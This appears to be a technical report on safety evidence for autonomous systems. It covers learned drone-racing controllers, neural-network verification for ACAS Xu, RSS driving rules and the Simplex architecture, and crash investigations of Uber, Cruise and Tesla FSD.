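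The Delft network replaced the low-level controller as well as the planner. It has three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands directly to the four motors 500 times a second. A conventional controller becomes unpredictable when the motors are near their limits, so removing it lets the network use the motors' full range. In training, the team varied the simulated drone's thrust, drag and other properties, typically by 40 to 50%, so that the network learned to fly many different drones.

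Perception remains modular. A trained network marks the pixels that belong to a gate, hand-written code finds the corners, a geometric calculation gives the drone's position, and a Kalman filter combines that position with readings from the inertial sensors.

The drone flew two laps of an 11-gate track in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final. Human pilots' times in other heats included 19.14 and 20.74 seconds. None of the three champions it faced recorded a finishing time against it, but the drone didn't record one in the final either. The tournament is good evidence that the drone was faster than the pilots, but three heats are too few to tell whether it crashes less often than they do.

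*Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a rival entry at the same event that kept separate planning and control modules. The entry's top speed in the main time trial was 43 km/h, while MonoRace reached about 100 km/h on the track. The teams differed in many other ways, so the gap doesn't show how much the separate modules reduced speed.

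### Results from 2026

At the second Abu Dhabi championship in January 2026, human pilot Minchan Kim beat the autonomous drone of TII Racing, a team from a local research institute, in a best-of-nine final. TII Racing recorded the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). DroneDJ (2026) reports that the final was level at four wins each when the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover. Kaufmann and colleagues had pointed out a similar weakness in Swift, which had not been trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can often carry on after one.

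Kim's win casts doubt on the claim that AI has overtaken human racers, but it isn't evidence in favor of engineered pipelines. Learned controllers have stayed ahead of those pipelines since 2023, and Bahnam and colleagues still describe learned controllers as the state of the art.

### Why learning had the advantage

Racing suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a few equations describe a drone's flight closely enough for training, and a computer can run them very quickly. Swift's initial training took 50 minutes and covered 100 million simulated steps. In home robots, by contrast, unrealistic simulated motion was one factor that limited the end-to-end policies.

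Races are also short, lasting well under a minute, and the policy earns a reward for every metre it moves closer to the next gate. NetHack has neither advantage. Even the racing reward needed correcting. An early Delft policy switched the motors between minimum and maximum power so often that they overheated, so the team added a penalty for abrupt changes.

The course is simple and known in advance. Both Swift and MonoRace rely on a map of the gates, and MonoRace's vision software depends on their rectangular shape. In a race with four autonomous drones on the track at once, MonoRace could not detect the others and flew into one.

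Finally, a crashed drone usually just needs repairs. The Delft team could try increasingly aggressive networks, crash, study the logs and fly again. A driverless-car company can do this in simulation but not on a public road. nuPlan's learned planners also took the lead only after researchers trained them in simulated traffic, where crashes do no damage.

### What a safety case could rest on

Flight records provide limited evidence for a safety case. The most reliable Delft network completed 38 of 43 flights. If those flights were independent and typical, we could be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 23% of flights. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to hardware or unfinished development work, but a safety case has to cover hardware failures too.

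The Delft results give a reason not to rely on simulation for the millions of extra flights it could supply. The simulator predicted lap times closely, but it poorly predicted crash rates, the most important figure for a safety case, because it didn't accurately reproduce the errors in the drone's position estimates.

Engineers might also be able to prove limits on the Delft network's commands for a given range of inputs, because the network has only about 10,000 parameters. Proving that the drone never hits a gate would also require a model of the air, the motors and the camera. During the fastest lap, some measured forces and motor speeds differed from the team's model by more than 30%, so a proof that allowed for errors of up to 30% would not have covered that lap.

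The simplest safety argument is that a strong enough barrier between the drone and people prevents a crash from hurting them, however the policy flies the drone. That works in a racing hall but not for a drone delivering parcels over a street.

### What disappeared with the trajectory

Engineers can inspect a planned trajectory before take-off. If it clears every gate frame by 30 centimetres, and the drone never strays more than 20 centimetres from it, the drone won't hit a gate. The second condition is harder to meet. In Song and colleagues' tests at full thrust, the drone didn't stay on the trajectory, so checking the plan would have given false assurance. At reduced thrust it stayed close enough to finish every lap, so this safety argument becomes usable at roughly the point where the pipeline has to fly the drone more slowly.

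Engineers can run a learned policy in simulation and inspect the path it takes, but nothing in the policy keeps the real drone on that path. After a crash, they have no plan to compare with the flight, so it's harder to tell whether the route was bad or the drone failed to follow a good one.

Engineers can still inspect the state estimate, which helped the Delft team diagnose several crashes. From the flight logs, the team found that violent manoeuvres had pushed the accelerometer past its limit, making the Kalman filter's estimate of the drone's position wrong. They added a rule that replaces the accelerometer reading with the model's prediction whenever the smoothed reading differs from that prediction by more than 22 m/s². The network that won the time trial crashed in two of its four flights without the rule and completed all three flights with it. Seven flights are too few to measure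 the improvement, but the diagnosis has separate support because the corrected estimate also reproduced the path of an earlier crash.

Researchers at Delft have since tried to remove the separate state estimator too. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that goes from an image of the gates' outlines to motor commands, and it reached 21 metres per second on a real drone. They also trained the network to output estimates of the drone's position, speed and physical properties, such as the camera angle, which engineers can log and compare with the flight. The policy uses the position estimate to track its progress round the course, but otherwise it acts on the network's internal state rather than on these estimates. A correct estimate in the log therefore wouldn't prove that the policy had used it.

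## Collision-avoidance rules that can be proved: ACAS Xu and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules for cars. Both describe collisions precisely enough for researchers to prove claims about avoiding them. They show that explicit structure can add a lot to a safety case, although a proof can still leave out a great deal.

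### From a decision table to 45 neural networks

ACAS Xu takes seven inputs: the distance and direction to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advisory. It picks one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

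For ACAS Xu, engineers wrote a model of how aircraft encounters unfold and set penalties for outcomes such as collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then calculated the expected penalty for each advisory in each situation and stored the results in five tables, one for each possible previous advisory. Each table covers nearly 90 million situations (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, 2026). In flight, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest stored situation and chooses the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. The tables count as hand-coded structure because they follow from a model and penalties that engineers wrote.

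The ACAS Xu lookup tables also take up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of separation. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters, and all 45 fit in less than three megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the original table in simulated encounters.

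The networks look worse when compared with the table entry by entry. Boniol and colleagues tested five of them and found that they agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of the situations that need no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of those that do. A disagreement isn't always dangerous, since a network might choose a weak turn where the table has a strong one. But confidence in the table doesn't automatically extend to the networks, so they need to be checked separately.

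### How Reluplex checks a network

Each hidden unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is active if its sum is positive and inactive if it is negative. Once a program fixes which units are active, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which computers handle easily. To verify a property, the program searches for an input that violates it. It proves the property if it can show that no such input exists.

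For example, a tiny network has one input *x* and two hidden units, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and its output is their sum. Engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each hidden unit can reach 1, so simple bounds show only that the output is at most 2. The program therefore splits the problem into two cases:

- If the first unit is active, *x* is at least 0. The second unit then gives 0, and the output is *x*, which is at most 1.
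- If the first unit is inactive, *x* is at most 0. The first unit then gives 0, and the output is −*x*, which is also at most 1.

This proves the property for every input in the range, although there are infinitely many. No amount of testing could do that.

Splitting on all 300 units of an ACAS Xu network could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that avoids most of them. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving linear problems, by letting units temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs those units one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible values of other units, and the team often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the rest.

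Reluplex can still be very slow on some networks, because the problem it solves is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved. A violation is easy to confirm by running the network on the offending input, but finding one or ruling it out is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a logic problem for which every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause names three conditions and is satisfied if at least one of them holds.

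The proof turns any such puzzle into a network. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃)) equals 1 when at least one of a clause's three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. The network computes this for each of the *n* clauses and adds up the results, so the output reaches *n* only if the input solves the whole puzzle. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A program that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach *n* would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

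### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on most of the 45 networks and others on just one. The table shows seven of them, and Reluplex proved the other three on one network each.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
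| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time for 1 network |
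| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 network |

The team decided the 35 violations were acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. The violation in the last row was a real departure from the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain that network. Proving the first property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing in total. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so its proofs weren't completely rigorous.

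### Safe advisories, unsafe flights

All ten properties cover a single step, in which a network receives one set of measurements and returns one advisory. A flight consists of many steps, and each turn changes the next measurements. A network that always advises a turn when an intruder is directly ahead may still advise the turn too late, or advise turning back too soon.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole flights. They made the task as easy as possible for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns, and an intruder flying straight at a constant speed. They counted a collision when the two aircraft were at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

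Bak and Tran's method works backwards from collisions. It rounds positions, speeds and headings before they reach the networks, so there are only finitely many inputs to try. It then divides all possible collisions into groups (1,267,200 in the first attempt). For each group, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, runs the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the turn that leads to the collision, and repeats the process from those positions. If it gets back to a point where the intruder is still out of range, more than 60,760 feet away, it has found a complete flight that ends in a collision. Bak and Tran then replayed such flights on the original networks, without rounding.

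They usually found a real collision within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Those angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers.

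Bak and Tran proved that the rounded version of the system is safe under a narrower range of conditions, in which its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The check took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they again found a collision when they used the original networks.

Random testing would have missed many of these flights. When the two aircraft were at different heights and closing vertically, a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained only 0.07 collisions on average, so more than 90% of batches would contain none. By the rule of three, a batch with no collisions supports only the claim that fewer than about two random encounters in a million end in a collision.

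The study does not show whether the learning was at fault. It tested the networks but not the table they imitate, which might fail in some of the same encounters. In one collision, the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. That looks more like a mistake in choosing the system's range than in the training.

Researchers have since looked for ways to keep the table's exact decisions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid that looks up the current situation in a smaller stored table and uses a network only if it isn't there. Boniol and colleagues removed the networks and converted each table into a decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no tests on the measurements in which branches that lead to the same results are merged. One table of nearly 90 million entries became a diagram with about 484,000 nodes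 and identical advisories. A program can check properties of the diagram exactly and give a precise counterexample if one fails. Using the diagram removes the error that the networks introduced, but it doesn't prove that the table itself prevents collisions over a whole flight.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Verification has become much faster since 2017. Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition, which had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 13 tools. The benchmark based on the ten ACAS Xu properties has 186 cases, and three tools solved them all, each in under two minutes. They proved that the property held in 139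 cases and found violations in the other 47. The table shows how many cases the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved on networks of different sizes.

| Networks | Parameters | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

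The type of network matters as well as its size. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but α,β-CROWN solved a smaller share of their cases, partly because the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks exclude easy cases. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, though it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

The properties proved for large networks are also much narrower than those for ACAS Xu. A typical proof shows that a classifier gives one particular photograph the same label if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range, but not that it will label the next photograph correctly. Faster computers won't help prove that a car's camera network detects every pedestrian, because no one has yet specified that property.

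Proofs about a machine's motion are still limited to very small systems. In one benchmark, verification tools check whether a learned controller with 275 parameters keeps a simplified two-dimensional model of a quadrotor stable. Two tools solved all 80 cases, but the proofs apply only to the simplified model.

Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, but this is harder to scale. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, from November 2025, found only four of the competition's benchmark suites that one such verifier could reasonably handle, and their networks have at most about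 a million parameters.

### A safe following distance for cars

RSS starts from the rules instead of a network. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted cars to cause no more than one death per billion hours of driving, and estimated that showing this by road testing would take 30 billion miles.

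No car can avoid every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on all sides, can't stop one of them from swerving into it. RSS is therefore designed to guarantee only that the car will never cause a crash. Its five rules are not to hit anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on right of way, to take care where visibility is limited, and to avoid a crash whenever the car can do so without causing another.

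The first rule becomes a formula for the minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max).

The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The formula describes a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_max. The rear car may still be accelerating at a during its reaction time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

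Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s². The safe following distance then depends heavily on how hard the rear car can be relied on to brake.

| Rear car's minimum braking | Reaction distance | Rear car's braking distance | Front car's braking distance | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 10.4 m | 57.8 m | 25.0 m | 43.2 m |
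| 6 m/s² | 10.4 m | 38.5 m | 25.0 m | 23.9 m |

The proof is valid for both rows, but an engineer who picks the wrong one can cause a crash. If the car keeps a gap of 23.9 metres on a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the stationary car ahead at 12.4 m/s, or about 45 km/h.

The proof that a car following the rule never hits the one in front goes step by step through time. A gap shorter than the minimum is "dangerous", and the car must then brake as the formula assumes. A collision can't happen before the gap becomes dangerous. When the gap first becomes dangerous, it is still just long enough for the car to stop, by the definition of the minimum. The car brakes until it stops or the gap is safe again, and the same argument then applies from that point. *Slow Down, Move Over*, a 2023 study, checked this part of RSS with a theorem prover and translated the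 model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

RSS is also easy to audit. After a rear-end crash, investigators can put the logged speeds into the formula and see whether the car had kept a safe distance and braked when it should have. This check is reliable only if the sensor measurements in the log are accurate.

### The Simplex architecture

RSS doesn't specify how a car should drive when nothing is dangerous, so engineers can leave that to a learned planner and use RSS as a runtime check. This is an example of the Simplex architecture, which is unrelated to the simplex algorithm in Reluplex. Engineers have used the architecture in pacemakers, advanced aircraft electronics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars, according to *S3A* (2012).

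The architecture has an untrusted controller that performs well, a trusted fallback simple enough to verify, and a rule for switching between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the fallback in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, as a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. The switching rule can also return control to the untrusted controller once the danger has passed.

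*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets out the logic for switching to a fallback controller. Engineers first define which states are forbidden, such as two cars touching. They then work out which of the remaining states are recoverable, meaning that the fallback can keep the system within that set indefinitely. For a car following another, these are the states in which braking immediately would still prevent a collision. The switching rule hands control to the fallback slightly before the system reaches the edge of this set, to allow for how far the system can move in one time step.

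If the system starts in a recoverable state, it will then never enter a forbidden one, whatever the untrusted controller does. That controller can be a network with billions of parameters that nobody understands. The guarantee rests on the following premises:

- **Correct perception.** The measured positions and speeds must be right, or have errors no larger than the engineers allowed for.
- **A correct model.** The vehicle must brake and turn as the model predicts, and other road users must stay within the assumed limits.
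- **A fallback always within reach.** The switch has to happen while the fallback can still prevent a collision. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft can't stop in the air and needs a different safe manoeuvre.

Some versions relax the requirement for a verified fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. The proof still depends on a correct model of how the aircraft move.

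Zhao and colleagues had this kind of guarantee in mind when they suggested that simple, verified safety subsystems could justify high confidence before road testing. How much confidence the guarantee deserves depends on the three premises, and most objections to RSS are about one of them.

### Overcaution, missed objects and social rules

Critics worry that a car that always prepares for the worst will drive too timidly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the problem. If the car assumed that the one ahead could stop instantly, the first example would need a gap of 68 metres instead of 43, and traffic wouldn't flow normally. They propose that regulators set reasonable parameter values, which could differ for wet or icy roads. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a 2022 introduction to the model, lists later work on fitting the parameters to recorded human driving and on swerving instead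 of braking.

This is a sensible compromise, but it limits what the proof guarantees. If regulators set the assumed maximum braking at 8 m/s² and the car ahead brakes at 9, the rear car can hit it without breaking any rule. Under RSS, the rear car would not be responsible, but its passengers could still be hurt. A safety case would therefore need data on how often other drivers exceed the assumed limits.

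Missed objects are a more serious problem. A car can't use the formula to keep a safe distance from a motorcycle that its sensors haven't detected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems be able to detect every object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate perception. If each system dangerously misses an object once in 100,000 hours, and the misses are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is better than their target.

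However, that calculation depends heavily on the two systems failing independently. If 1% of the misses affect both, for example because of fog or a gap in shared training data, the joint failure rate rises to one in 10 million hours, a hundred times worse than the target. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that faults of this kind are common in learned components. It applies the Simplex idea to perception by running a simpler, safer detection method alongside the learned one. This helps if the simpler method fails in different situations, which engineers would have to test.

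RSS must also distinguish assertive driving, which it allows, from aggressive driving, which it forbids. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that this distinction depends on what a particular society accepts, so a merge that seems normal in one city may seem reckless in another. The paper also notes that RSS states its rules as equations of motion, whose logical consequences nobody can derive directly, so it rewrites the rules in a logic of obligations and permissions. Engineers can then check whether the rules contradict each other, but people still have to decide what counts as reckless.

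## Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023: crashes traced to hand-written logic

A proof about safe following distances assumes that the car has a correct description of the road. An Uber self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and a Cruise car in San Francisco in 2023 had incorrect descriptions, and their programmed responses helped cause serious harm. Both cars kept detailed logs, so investigators could identify the decisions that failed and time them to a fraction of a second.

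### Tempe: a pedestrian the car never recognized

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A test car from Uber's self-driving division, a modified Volvo XC90, was approaching at about 45 mph. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car hit and killed Herzberg.

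The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table shows how the software classified Herzberg and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
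| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

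The sensors therefore detected Herzberg in plenty of time. The car was about 110 metres away 5.6 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped by braking at about 1.8 m/s², roughly a quarter of the maximum the software allowed.

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a typical goal for its class. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. Three seconds of positions would have shown something moving sideways across the road, but 2.5 seconds before impact the software had only a tenth of a second of history for the object it had newly classified as a bicycle, so it assumed the object would follow its lane.

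The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still use someone's measured speed to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

### The one-second delay

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had a roughly correct description, a bicycle directly in the car's path, but another rule then kept the car from braking.

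Uber's software classified a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber said it added this delay because false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently. The car gave the operator no warning when the delay began.

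After the delay, the car would brake if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. Braking that builds at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², so even without the delay, the car did not have enough time left to reach its braking limit. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

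The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of how these rules affected the impact speed. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Police found that the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond, full braking from the start of the delay would have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph, a speed at which pedestrians are much more likely to survive.

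### The disabled brakes and the distracted operator

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever it was driving the car. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked. The factory system was the closest thing the car had to an independent runtime check, and Uber disabled it without fully replacing its function.

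That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including almost all of the last six seconds. Uber had also recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The software's limitations appear in the findings as a risk that Uber did not manage adequately. This is a reasonable way to assign causes, because test software is expected to fail and the safeguards exist for that reason. But it means that Herzberg's death can't be blamed on the code alone.

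Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had ended in a death and the software had never changed, the rule of three would support only a claim of fewer than one fatal crash in about 17,000 trips.

### San Francisco: the first impact

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, crossed an intersection alongside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi hit her too, stopped briefly, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

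Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators. Exponent measures time from the moment the taxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 s | The taxi begins to brake and steer |
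| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| +1.83 s | The taxi starts moving again |
| +5.8 s | The software detects a wheel-speed discrepancy and orders an immediate stop |
| +8.8 s | The taxi stops for good |

Exponent concluded that the taxi might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably would have hit her too. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues instead that the taxi had several possible ways to avoid her.

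Exponent's figures support the second view. To avoid contact, the taxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when the pedestrian landed in its lane. A car that waits until someone is in its lane would therefore have had to brake immediately. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier. The paths that Cruise's trained prediction network produced for the Nissan and the pedestrian had already shown that the two might collide, but the planner considered only whether either path would cross the taxi's own.

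### The pull-over manoeuvre

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based partly on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact occurred. In this crash, a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact led the car to move to the outermost lane before stopping. Getting out of traffic is usually a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, the engineering term for the safe state a car should be in after a failure.

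The software got two facts wrong. It recorded a side impact because it located the impact from the object's last tracked position, and just before the collision the laser scanners could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The taxi was also already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move, but the software did not register this because the edge of that lane was labelled incorrectly on the map.

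The taxi drove forward at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. The taxi stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

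The Simplex architecture requires a fallback that keeps the system safe from every state in which it might take over. The Cruise car's fallback, pulling over, was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software didn't establish that before moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for a remote operator's confirmation before moving. This would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic, but that is much less serious than the risk of dragging someone. Staying still isn't always safe either, for example on a railway crossing, so engineers can't rely on one manoeuvre for every crash.

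### Reasonable rules and wrong descriptions

In both crashes, the software applied a rule that was reasonable for the inputs engineers had foreseen to a wrong description of the world. Bicycles usually follow their lane, and a car hit from the side usually should get out of traffic. We would expect this kind of accident if hand-coded structure moves the difficulty into perception instead of removing it.

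Cruise's design avoided one of Uber's mistakes, which was to assume that an unknown object would stay still. When responding to a collision, Cruise's software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle or similarly large as a person, even if it couldn't classify the object. Exponent therefore ruled out the unstable classification of the pedestrian as a cause of the dragging. However, this cautious default didn't protect against errors in the object's position.

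Better perception alone would not have fixed every fault. Cruise's mislabelled lane edge was an error in the map, which is hand-coded structure. Uber's braking delay took effect when the software had correctly identified an imminent collision, so the rule was bad even when the software perceived the situation correctly.

### What the companies could repair

Investigators could identify particular rules, so the companies could change them. Uber's revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and it brakes as hard as its limits allow even if braking can only make a crash less severe. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving and put a second operator back in each car. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

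In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 driverless cars and updated their collision software so that they would stay stopped after a crash like this one.

These repairs are specific, and engineers can test them by replaying the recorded crash. They provide much less evidence about how the car will handle the next unusual situation. A repair can also fail to fix the problem it targets, as when Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses illegally after a software update.

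Engineers could have found Uber's prediction fault before the crash by working out on paper what the software would do with an object whose class kept changing. Explicit rules make this kind of review possible but don't ensure that a company does it, and the NTSB found Uber's risk assessment inadequate.

### Who controls the evidence

The Tempe investigation relied on data and playback tools that Uber supplied, although investigators could check the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders. Getting the facts from Cruise was harder after the San Francisco crash.

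By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but they didn't point it out. Connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, accusing it of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

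Exponent worked for Cruise and said it couldn't guarantee that the company's data was complete. Large parts of the public version of its analysis are redacted, including most of the description of how the software chose a response to a collision. Stanford CIS (2024) criticized these redactions and noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had to base an independent analysis of the crash on the published reports. Outsiders can therefore learn which decision failed but can't check the surrounding rules for similar faults.

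Even the NTSB's detailed timeline doesn't show why the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle.

### Investigating Tesla's driving system

A federal investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, gives some idea of what investigators can recover from an end-to-end system. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates using cameras, while a human driver must supervise. The comparison is imperfect because at least one of the crashes happened in 2023, before Tesla widely released its end-to-end version for city streets in 2024, and because the investigation focuses on a separate FSD component that is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

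*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, reports that the investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

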